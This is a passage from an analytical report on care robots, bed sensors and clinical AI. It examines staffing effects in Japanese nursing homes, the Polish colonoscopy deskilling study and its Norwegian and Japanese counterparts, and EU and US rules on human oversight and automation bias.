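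The average plan covered 0.21 robots per home. Compared with having no plan, the published estimates imply that this raised the share of homes with a robot by about 9 percentage points and the number of care workers by about 2.5%. If robots explain all of the extra workers, then for a home that adopts them

effect on care workers = 2.5% / 0.09 = 28%.

The paper reports a 28% increase in care workers and a 39% increase in nurses. All of the growth was in staff on flexible contracts, who often work part-time. About a third of homes have trouble keeping staff, and adoption also made a home 26 percentage points less likely to report this, which would nearly eliminate the problem.

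Dividing by such a small number makes the result fragile. If something other than robots gave homes in the subsidising prefectures just 1% more care workers, the apparent effect of robots would rise by about 11 percentage points. The average home has 42 care workers, so a 28% increase means almost twelve more, which is a lot to attribute to a few machines. In a direct comparison that adjusted for other differences, homes with robots had 4% more care workers than homes without them, and the difference was not statistically significant.

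According to the study, homes in areas where hiring was difficult may have been more likely to buy robots, which would have hidden the benefit in the simple comparison. Labour markets were similar in prefectures with and without subsidies. This is a reasonable defence, but it can't rule out every other difference between the prefectures. The survey counted people, not hours, so the extra part-timers may not have added any time with residents.

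Earlier versions of the analysis had different findings. A Stanford HAI summary describes little effect on overall staffing and higher turnover among regular care workers. Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka (2021), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, found more staff on flexible contracts and lower monthly wages for regular nurses. Shorenstein APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality* claims the researchers could "confidently isolate" the causal effects on the workforce, but the paper's claims are more cautious.

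The subsidy analysis didn't measure ulcers, restraints or falls, so the findings about the quality of care still depend on the two surveys.

### Whether short-staffed homes bought more robots

The 2017 data allow a rough test of whether nursing homes with overworked staff are more likely to delegate care to machines. Homes with robots had 0.72 care workers per resident, and homes without them had 0.68. Retention was a problem for 31% of homes with robots and 33% of homes without them. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the data give no sign that the most understaffed homes had turned to machines. However, the survey counted staff after the robots arrived, and the robots may have eased an earlier shortage. The data also don't show how overworked carers use sensors.

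Robots could also change who is on duty. Lee told The Robot Report that robot use was associated with more demand for part-time, less experienced staff and less demand for experienced staff. A part-timer who works two nights a week sees less of each resident, so she is less likely to notice when one is quieter than usual. According to the Cato Institute brief, however, lower turnover leaves a home with more workers who know what its residents need. Either effect could change how well staff know residents, even if no individual worker checked on them less.

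### What a night round tells a carer

Suppose a carer looks in on each resident for one minute every two hours. Over an eight-hour night, she sees each resident for four minutes, less than 1% of the time. A sensor covers the whole night and doesn't wake anyone. The sensor is clearly better at detecting when a resident gets up, because the carer would almost never be in the room at that moment.

An alert helps only if staff can reach the resident in time. Experience Life's *Pumping Irony* describes devices that warn staff when a resident is in danger of falling out of bed. But if the resident is on his feet within 20 seconds and the carer needs a minute to reach him, she may arrive after he has fallen. Such delays might be one reason falls at night decreased by only 7%.

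A visit can also reveal problems that a bed sensor misses. A sensor might report a quiet night for an 88-year-old woman because she is lying still and breathing 16 times a minute. A carer who goes in might find that she is awake and frightened, that her sheet is wet, or that she feels hot. If the carer turns her over, they might see a red patch on her heel, the start of a pressure ulcer.

Carers also learn about a resident's condition from physical care. When a carer washes a resident, she sees his bruises, rashes and swollen ankles, and whether his ribs stand out more than they did last month. When she helps him out of bed, she can feel how much weight he takes on his own legs and see whether he winces. She learns all this by doing the job, without having to decide to check.

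How much a carer still learns about a resident's condition from lifting him probably depends on the design of the lifting aid. A wearable aid supports the carer's back while she holds the resident, so she can still feel him getting weaker. A machine that carries his whole weight may stop her feeling this, though she is still beside him and can see his face. If she uses the time and energy it saves to talk to him, she may learn more about his condition than she would by lifting him herself.

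Sensors can also provide information that carers lack. If a man who usually gets up once a night gets up five times, a sensor that keeps a record will show the change, which a carer on her rounds could easily miss. It might be the first sign of an infection, but someone has to read the record and ask why he is getting up. A sensor can help with the first level of situation awareness for the few things it measures, but the second level still depends on someone who knows the resident.

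Eggleston and colleagues surveyed more than 700 managers in January 2020, and 77% agreed that monitoring devices help workers understand and monitor residents' behaviour. But the managers were judging what other people know. The finding that 32% of workers reported fewer visits is also inconclusive, since the visits they dropped may have done little except wake residents.

These studies didn't compare sensor-guided rounds with routine ones. A good comparison would randomly assign floors of a home to one type of round or the other. At the end of the night, researchers would ask the carers which residents had been in pain, had slept badly or needed a doctor, then have a nurse examine the residents to check the answers. They would also have to measure how well the residents slept, because waking everyone every two hours could tell a carer a great deal but would disrupt the residents' sleep.

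### What nurses and carers expect

In several recent studies, researchers asked care staff about robots and AI, but most of those interviewed had hardly used them. For *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement* (2026), Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues held online discussions with 38 intensive-care nurses in Istanbul about five invented scenarios, including one in which an AI gave persuasive but misleading advice. Thirty-five of the nurses never or rarely used AI for problems in intensive care.

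They were confident that they would check its advice. One said she never applies anything she hasn't seen herself, and another pointed out that nurses question doctors' orders too. They may well mean it, but people's expectations are weak evidence of what they will do on a busy shift. Most students in the prescribing experiment missed the unflagged medicines despite instructions to double-check, and the nurse in San Francisco gave the tablets despite her doubts.

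The nurses' accounts of what they learn at the bedside are more convincing, because they draw on experience. One said that when she enters a room, she understands many things from a patient's "facial expression, colour, and behaviours". Another would not let a robot into a patient's room unless he went with it. Nursing homes, by contrast, use bed sensors so that carers don't have to be in the room. The Istanbul nurses were happy for robots to take over transport and paperwork, and some hoped this would give them more time with patients.

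Tan, Chan and Taye (2026) interviewed 16 ward nurses in Singapore in 2023 and 2024 for *Inpatient Nurses’ Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots*. The nurses' hospital had tried robots only on a small scale, for jobs such as delivering supplies and showing patients educational material. The nurses were cautiously optimistic, but they worried about patient safety, the loss of human touch and their professional identity.

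Loss of expertise is not prominent in these studies. The nurses in Istanbul worried that a machine would lack their judgment and that they would be blamed for its mistakes, but losing that judgment themselves was not among the study's main themes. Their average age was 28, and the Singapore nurses were all between 21 and 32, so many of them were still building their skills. For them, never learning a skill (never-skilling) may be a bigger risk than losing it (deskilling), and people find it hard to notice that they lack a skill they never had.

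The ethical literature covers more possibilities but doesn't show how common they are. Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care*, reviewed 248 publications, in which some writers argue that robots could prevent neglect by relieving exhausted carers and others argue that residents could come to depend on machines that then break down.

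Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, asked 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile to rate four kinds of robot. The caregivers were generally positive, especially about robots for logistics and heavy physical work, and less so about robots for tasks with a lot of personal interaction. This preference is sensible because it protects caregivers' backs and their relationships with patients, but caregivers also get to know patients through physical work. For example, a caregiver helping a man into bed can notice that he is weaker than he was the day before.

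## Colonoscopy in Poland after AI was introduced

The nurses in Istanbul and Singapore did not worry prominently about losing their skill, and few researchers have measured whether clinicians do lose it. The best-known measurement comes from Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. After these doctors started using detection software, they found growths in fewer patients than before on days when the software was off. Researchers disagree about the cause, and studies in Norway and Japan found no such decline.

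### What the detection rate counts

An adenoma is a benign growth in the lining of the large bowel. Most never turn into cancer, but some do, so doctors remove the ones they find. In a colonoscopy, the endoscopist pushes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining while slowly pulling the tube back.

The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma or cancer. A patient with five adenomas counts the same as a patient with one, so missing four of the five doesn't lower the rate. Even so, patients whose endoscopists have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

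A doctor can miss an adenoma because it sits behind a fold and never appears on the screen, or because it appears and she doesn't notice it. The software helps only with adenomas on the screen. It analyses the video live and draws a green box around anything that looks like a polyp, which is any growth on the lining of the colon. The doctor still decides what to remove, so this is decision support, but she may rely on the software to spot some of the polyps.

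A clinician who overlooks an adenoma on the screen has failed at noticing, the first of Endsley's levels. The detection rate is therefore a better measure of awareness than a count of accepted recommendations, although adenomas that the camera never showed also lower it.

### Six points lower

Four Polish centres introduced Olympus's ENDO-AID software in late 2021 as part of a trial. The software switched on or off automatically depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations from roughly the three months before its introduction with those done in the three months afterwards on days when the software was off, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

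Before AI was introduced, endoscopists found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). After it was introduced, they found one in 145 of 648 colonoscopies done without it (22.4%).

absolute drop = 28.4% − 22.4% = 6.0 percentage points

relative drop = 6.0 / 28.4 = 21%

The 95% confidence interval for the absolute drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 patients, 39 more than they did. *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*, a Czech news article on Centrum.cz, points out that the new rate was also below the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's 25% minimum.

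After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The odds are the number of examinations with a finding divided by the number without one, so a rate of 28.4% means odds of about 0.40. Multiplying by 0.69 gives 0.27, which corresponds to a rate of about 21.5%, so the adjustment barely changed the result.

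The doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas, which are larger or more abnormal, per examination before AI was introduced and 0.063 after. They found six cancers before and eight after. This is mildly reassuring, but such findings are rare, and the figures for advanced adenomas are compatible with a fall or a rise of about half.

The drop also varied widely between centres.

| Centre | Before AI | After, with AI off | Change in points |
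|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest drops, as did the individual doctors with the highest starting rates. The rate for the five women endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, so the women accounted for about two-thirds of the decline in findings.

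Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regression to the mean may explain the large drops. A centre with an unusually high rate in one three-month period has probably had some luck, and will tend to have a lower rate in the next. This can explain which centres' rates fell most, but not why the overall rate fell, because nobody chose these four centres for having high rates that autumn.

### Busier centres and different patients

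Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, suspects that a heavier workload, rather than the software, caused the drop in adenoma detection. He points out in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before the software was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those with and without AI. That is a 74% increase, and tired or hurried doctors may find fewer adenomas.

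However, the total workload may have risen much less. The study included only diagnostic colonoscopies, which doctors do to investigate symptoms or follow up earlier findings, for example. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from the waiting list. Some of the additional examinations therefore replaced screening examinations that the first count had left out. The paper doesn't include a total with screening, so the doctors may have worked longer days, or worked the same hours but seen different patients.

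The change in patients is a problem in itself. The median age fell from 62 to 59, and doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but in 14.8% of younger ones. The adjustment for age only separated patients under 60 from the rest, so it would treat a group of 61-year-olds and a group of 75-year-olds as the same. The share of men also rose, which should have increased detection, because men have more adenomas. The reason for the examination was missing from the records of 37% of the patients.

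Patients from a waiting list may be less urgent cases, but they didn't necessarily have fewer adenomas. In this study, doctors found adenomas less often in patients with alarm symptoms such as bleeding or weight loss (20.3%) than in everyone else (26.5%). A change in the mix of patients could therefore have raised or lowered the detection rate. *Augmentation or erosion* adds seasonal variation and longer-term trends to the possible explanations, since comparing autumn with winter can't rule them out.

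The examinations with AI provide a partial check. On AI days in the same months, the doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3%), compared with 22.4% on days without AI and 28.4% the previous autumn. Busier days or healthier patients would have lowered both of the later rates, with the software making up some of the loss. Lost skill would produce the same pattern if the software compensated for only part of it. The difference between days with and without AI could also be chance, because a standard calculation puts the benefit of AI between −1.5 and 7.5 percentage points.

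In 20 earlier randomised trials, AI raised the detection rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points compared with examinations without it. Based on the Polish figures, Budzyń and colleagues argue that the doctors in those trials may have performed below their usual standard when the AI was off, which would make AI look better than it is. If that effect were as large as the Polish drop, only about 2 of the 8 points would be a real improvement.

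A large American study avoided this problem. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that 42 randomly chosen facilities for military veterans received detection software and 97 did not, so doctors at the 97 had no software to get used to. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where the software was available and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% where it wasn't, a 4.9-point difference between the two changes. AI probably helps doctors find more adenomas while it is on. The study didn't test how the same doctors did without it, and Jason Dominitz, its first author, still regards deskilling as an open question.

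### Less ability or less effort

An endoscopist may find fewer adenomas because she no longer recognises them, which would be deskilling, or because she has stopped looking as hard. Osmani doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose their skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

Budzyń and colleagues also emphasise effort, despite the word "deskilling" in their title. They suspect that doctors who rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when working without it. In an interview published by The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk said the drop pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". According to Centrum.cz, Romańczyk also said the team could not tell whether the doctors saw less or examined patients differently, and had not checked whether the drop was reversible. The team had no data on how long each doctor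 spent inspecting the bowel, which would have been a useful clue.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the study, propose that the doctors had redirected their attention. An endoscopist who trusts the software to spot polyps may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole lining or deciding which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation and consider it harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the software is off or wrong. The idea is reasonable, but the Polish figures give it little support. If the doctors had shifted their attention to something more useful, one would expect some other result to improve, but they found no more advanced adenomas than before.

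In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues. With AI on, endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen, and they more often mistook normal lining for polyps. Levartovsky and Kopylov infer that doctors wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically. But the experiment measured what doctors do while they have AI, and this habit could explain the Polish result only if it persisted on days without AI. That is plausible for doctors who alternated between days with and without it, but nobody recorded their eye movements.

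The letter also points out that the Polish detection rate left out sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also turn into cancer. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that the drop might have been larger if these had been included, because finding them takes more mental effort. They describe their study as a source of hypotheses and call for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

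### Norway and Japan

Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish study, also worked on a Norwegian one that tested whether any effect remains after the software is removed. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

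| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies beforehand, found more polyps with AI. After the AI was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from its results before AI. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the doctors in their own study had stopped. They suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using the software.

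The result for the experienced doctors is less conclusive than it looks. The interval for their odds ratio, after removal versus before, runs from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, their rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as in Poland. The Norwegian researchers ignored polyps under 5 mm, so their results wouldn't show whether doctors had started to miss polyps that small. The software also didn't help the experienced doctors even while it was on. Pedersen and colleagues think some may have been reluctant to use it, and doctors who pay little attention to software are unlikely to come to depend on it.

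A Japanese study resembles the Polish one more closely, because its doctors continued to work both with and without AI. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a hospital that had installed the software in half its examination rooms. They compared 2,356 patients examined with AI and 2,356 similar patients examined without it over three years. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) puts the number of endoscopists at 53.

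They tracked each group of doctors with a running total that rose when the doctors found more adenomas than expected and fell when they found fewer. In examinations without AI, doctors whose detection rate was at least 25% before the software arrived kept improving, and the others stayed about the same. So using AI in alternate terms doesn't always lower unaided detection, and the timing difference that Pedersen and colleagues describe can't fully explain why the Polish result is unique.

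Over three years, though, doctors could improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss caused by the software. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomes the Japanese result, acknowledges that the study came from a single centre and that the research team included developers of the software. It also says the Polish drop was largest among less experienced endoscopists, but that can't be right in the usual sense of "less experienced", since all 19 had done more than 2,000 examinations.

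The Japanese data led to a separate dispute about whether AI distracts doctors from serious growths. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI (1.8% against 0.7%). In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team reports 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. With 2,356 patients in each group, that is 1.3% against 0.7%, so the published percentages must have some other basis. The cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, and the team argues that doctors would be unlikely to miss anything so large, with or without AI. More of the patients with cancer had probably ended up in the rooms without AI.

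Henry and East think the detection rate predicts later cancer because it reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel. If software finds extra tiny adenomas, the rate goes up without the doctor being any more thorough. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that such software reduces bowel cancer. Henry and East's objection applies to examinations with AI, but the Polish drop occurred in examinations without it, where the rate should still reflect the doctor's own thoroughness.

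### How to tell the explanations apart

A doctor who has stopped trying hard still has her skill, so showing her that her detection rate has fallen, or asking her to spend longer on each inspection, might restore the rate within days. If she no longer recognises a flat adenoma when she sees one, extra time and encouragement won't help much, and she needs training or regular practice without AI. Neither remedy would help if the rate fell because the patients had changed.

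Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without the software, in a random order. For this question, it would help to include some doctors who never use the software, because even a few months with it might change how a doctor works afterwards. Researchers could randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without it for six months, then remove it. Before and after those six months, every doctor would watch the same recorded colonoscopies and look for adenomas already known to be there. The researchers would also track adenoma detection in ordinary work for several months after removing the software.

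| Cause of the drop | Recorded examinations | Ordinary work after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Less effort | AI users do as well as the others | AI users find less, but could recover quickly |
| Lost skill | AI users do worse | AI users find less, and recover only with practice |
| Different patients or busier days | No difference | Both groups find less |

The recordings would keep the patients and the workload the same for everyone. Because every doctor would see the same pictures, they would also separate skill at noticing abnormalities from skill at exposing the lining. The main weakness is that people try harder in a test, but that is useful here because the test is meant to show the best they can do. Detecting a drop from 28.4% to 22.4% in ordinary work would take roughly 830 examinations in each group, and more in practice, because examinations by the same doctor tend to have similar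 results.

### Doctors who trained with the software

The endoscopists in the Polish deskilling study had learned their job long before AI arrived, whereas never-skilling concerns beginners. The clearest test of never-skilling in colonoscopy favoured the software. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, followed six new endoscopists in Kraków. Three had trained with ENDO-AID, the same product as in the deskilling study, and three without it. The researchers then looked at the first 1,000 examinations that each of them did alone without AI.

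The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found sessile lesions more often (12.5% against 7.1%) and took about nine minutes to inspect the bowel instead of eight, although the data on time were poor. Orzeszko and colleagues think the doctors learned to look carefully from the frequent alerts, whereas Levartovsky and Kopylov fear that doctors will form the opposite habit.

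The number of examinations makes this result look firmer than it is, because only six people took part. Orzeszko and colleagues cite detection rates among trainees ranging from 14% to 36%. Suppose that trainees' rates typically differ from the average by 6 points. Two groups of three would then typically differ by about

6 × √(1/3 + 1/3) = 4.9 points

by chance alone, which is almost the whole difference in Kraków. The trainees also had supervisors for at least 500 examinations, so software was not their only teacher. In Norway, the inexperienced doctors neither gained nor lost skill by a significant amount, but three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer after the software was removed.

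The opposite worry has less evidence behind it. An editorial on the American study, which the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* summarises, warns that AI could hide a trainee's lack of skill until someone takes the AI away. Dominitz wonders whether trainees will learn to look for green boxes instead of polyps. These concerns are reasonable, but they are not measured results.

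### Worry about losing skills

There is little evidence that AI causes deskilling elsewhere in medicine. The search reported in *Augmentation or erosion* found direct evidence of it in only one study, the Polish one. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support, but those doctors may have relaxed because they expected help, without losing any ability.

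Opinion surveys give a much stronger impression. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports a survey of American health-care workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried that over-reliance on AI would erode their skills. The survey doesn't show whether this is happening, since people can worry about a loss that never happens or fail to notice one that does. There is especially little evidence for the nurses' worry, because the studies described here tested doctors looking for growths on a screen. A nurse uses a different skill to recognise a leaking bowel from a man's breathing and swollen belly.

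People who use detection software every day may be less worried. In the American study, 124 endoscopists answered a survey. About three-quarters of them used the software in more than 80% of their screening and follow-up examinations, and only a quarter worried about relying on it too much. The two surveys asked different questions, so their results may not be comparable. These doctors may have learned from experience that the danger is small, or become complacent about it.

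### Skills that can safely lapse

Even if AI does erode a skill, the loss may not matter. In Rosenbluth's article about the Polish study, *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, Robert Wachter, who investigated the San Francisco overdose, argues that new technology often makes old skills obsolete without harming anyone. For example, eighteenth-century doctors examined a patient's heart and lungs without a stethoscope, which many doctors today would struggle to do.

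Surgeons now remove most gallbladders through keyhole incisions, so a young surgeon may have done few open operations. Most patients are better off because they recover faster. But if a patient bleeds heavily or the surgeon can't make out the anatomy, she may have to open the abdomen. She then needs the skill she has practised least, on one of her most difficult patients and with little time to find help. Bainbridge described the same problem for operators who take over only when something unusual has happened.

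Colonoscopy falls somewhere between these two examples. If the software breaks down, the hospital can usually postpone the examination or find a doctor who does well without it. The greater danger is that the software misses an adenoma while it is running, because nothing alerts the doctor to look for herself. Omer Ahmad, a London gastroenterologist who wrote an editorial on the Polish study, told Rosenbluth that AI also needs long-term human supervision, since an algorithm can perform worse as conditions change after its training.

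Hospitals could measure how much a doctor still contributes to detection by counting the adenomas she finds that the software failed to mark. If that number stayed close to zero for years, she could probably do without the skill of spotting adenomas, though she would still need the skill of exposing the lining to the camera. But the count would become less reliable as she stopped looking, because it would not include adenomas that both she and the software missed. A second doctor who had kept the skill would have to review a sample of the recordings to find those.

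## Rules and working practices meant to keep clinicians attentive

Having a second doctor review recordings is one way to keep a human check on software. The European Union has made human oversight a legal duty for much medical AI, although the duty won't apply to medical devices until August 2028. In the United States, some software is exempt from device regulation if a clinician can review the basis for its advice. Neither the EU nor the US rule guarantees that a busy nurse has time to check that advice, so effective oversight also depends heavily on how hospitals organise the work.

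### What the EU will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as amended, requires suppliers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, spot malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop the system safely. Suppliers must also help overseers stay aware of what the Act calls automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too readily.

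Knowing that software can be wrong is a weak safeguard on its own. Students in the Australian prescribing experiment knew that the alerts were sometimes wrong, yet most still missed the dangerous medicine when the software failed to flag it. The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, usually requiring two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for drug doses.

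Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system, stop using it if it may be dangerous, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell staff and their representatives before introducing it. The article doesn't mention time or numbers of patients, and it leaves employers free to organise their own resources. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe responsibility for automation bias as divided asymmetrically between suppliers and users. This matters on a ward because only the hospital can decide how many patients a nurse has, even if the supplier designs a good warning.

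### Which medical systems, and when

An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. EU device law generally requires this assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so the polyp detectors, sepsis alarms and drug controllers described earlier are probably high-risk.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that in July 2026 an amending law postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI. They now apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, and to a separate list of uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from 2 December 2027. The original Act also put emergency patient triage on that list, so software that ranks patients as they arrive at an emergency department may have to comply eight months sooner than other medical AI.

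A product already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect for it must comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private hospital could therefore keep using warning software released in 2027 for years without the software having to comply. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) reported in May that negotiators had also agreed on a way to limit the Act's requirements where device law already imposes similar ones.

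Suppliers don't yet have an official technical standard for oversight. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard for the AI Act had appeared, and it covered quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that employers must already support their staff's understanding of AI. But Legal 500 points out that they don't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding since the amendment.

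### When American software escapes regulation

In 2016 the US Congress exempted some decision support from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the regulator's current interpretation, which isn't legally binding. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the 29 January version, lists four conditions that the software must meet:

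- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a continuous heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single blood test result.
- It supports a clinician's decision without replacing or directing her judgment.
- It lets her review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that suppliers explain in plain language how they developed and tested the software. The software should also show the clinician the relevant facts about her patient and note any that are missing. Software for urgent decisions fails this condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review this information. The FDA adds that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. That is plausible. The prescribing experiment found no increase from interruptions or longer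 drug lists, but it didn't put students under a deadline.

The guidance gives examples of urgent decisions but no time limit that defines them. Software can go unregulated if it predicts a patient's general risk of future heart trouble, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Sepsis alarms and alerts based on hourly oxygen and heart rate readings count as devices.

The January revision also relaxed the treatment of software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. National Law Review notes that the guidance doesn't explain how the FDA will judge whether only one option is appropriate. A single recommendation is probably easier to accept without thinking than a list the clinician has to choose from. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways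 from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) nevertheless says the revision isn't a fundamental shift towards deregulation, because many existing policies remain.

The EU and the US take nearly opposite approaches to human review. According to Legal 500, a system can still be high-risk under the European Commission's draft guidelines when a human is involved in the decision. In the US, a clinician's ability to review the advice is one reason to leave the software unregulated.

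### One nurse with eight patients

Suppose a nurse has eight patients and gets a recommendation every four minutes, or 15 an hour. If a proper review takes two minutes, because she has to open the chart and compare the advice with the latest readings, then

time spent reviewing = 15 × 2 = 30 minutes an hour.

She has 30 minutes left for everything else, less than four minutes per patient. If she instead spends 15 seconds on each recommendation, they take her under four minutes an hour, but she hardly reviews them.

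In the US, some of the recommendations a nurse receives might come from regulated software and others not. An alert that a patient is getting worse would be a device function. A list of options for intravenous fluids, based on the day's blood tests, could be exempt, and the FDA gives almost exactly this example. The exemption depends on how the supplier intends the software to be used, and in the FDA's examples the clinician is "expected to have sufficient time". The nurse may have enough time for each decision about fluids on its own, but she runs out because she gets 180 recommendations in a twelve-hour shift, and that total isn't part of the FDA's test.

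In the EU, the supplier would have to give the clinician a way to override the advice, and the hospital would have to give her training, authority and "necessary support". She might have the override and the training but still lack the 30 minutes she needs. It is arguable whether "necessary support" includes time, and a court or regulator may eventually have to decide.

### Whether oversight only assigns blame

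This nurse's position resembles one that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She compares people who supervise automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the nearest person takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

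A legal duty to oversee AI could expose clinicians to more blame. If a nurse accepts a wrong recommendation, the log may record that she tapped "accept" after three seconds, and the hospital can produce her training certificate. She would then be seen as an overseer who failed in her duty, rather than as a busy nurse who missed something. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, one expert complains that people treat oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a human is looking at it.

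TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* reports that a new framework from the American Medical Association and the Digital Medicine Society keeps physicians ultimately responsible for decisions. The framework also gives them a say in which tasks must stay with them, which helps an overloaded doctor more than a reminder that she is responsible.

The law can also bind employers, which is the best reply to Elish's objection. Article 26 already requires the hospital to provide training and support. The logs could help the nurse too, because a record of 180 recommendations in one shift is good evidence that nobody could have reviewed them all. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also allows national laws and collective agreements to give workers better protection when employers use AI. A union could negotiate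 a maximum number of recommendations per nurse, or protected time to review them.

This reply shows that the law could protect the nurse, though it doesn't yet do so reliably. "Necessary support" is vague, and a hospital under financial pressure will probably read it as requiring little spending. The FDA's guidance protects her even less, because it covers which software counts as a device and creates no staffing duties. Unless the rules set a number for staffing or review time, Elish's objection remains strong.

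### What six working practices would cost

Hospitals can act without waiting for the law. The times below are rough assumptions for the nurse with eight patients.

| Practice | How it should help | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the advice | She has to form her own view of the patient | 20 seconds each, or 5 minutes an hour |
| Giving a reason for accepting | She has to find a fact that supports the advice | 15 seconds each, or almost 4 minutes an hour |
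| Planned sessions without AI | She practises what the software usually does | An hour a month |
| Showing what a device compensates for | She can see a problem behind a steady reading | A few seconds per look |
| Drills for device failure | She learns that the device fails, and how to take over | Two hours a year |
| Workload limits | She has more time for each patient | On a ward of 24, a fourth nurse on every shift |

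Having a fourth nurse is by far the most expensive measure because it adds 12 working hours per shift. Most of the others cost little but take time from the person who has none to spare.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Software can hide its recommendation until the clinician has entered her own. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for abnormalities in X-rays with help from AI. Those who had to give their own judgment first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, so their greater independence did not necessarily make them more accurate. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

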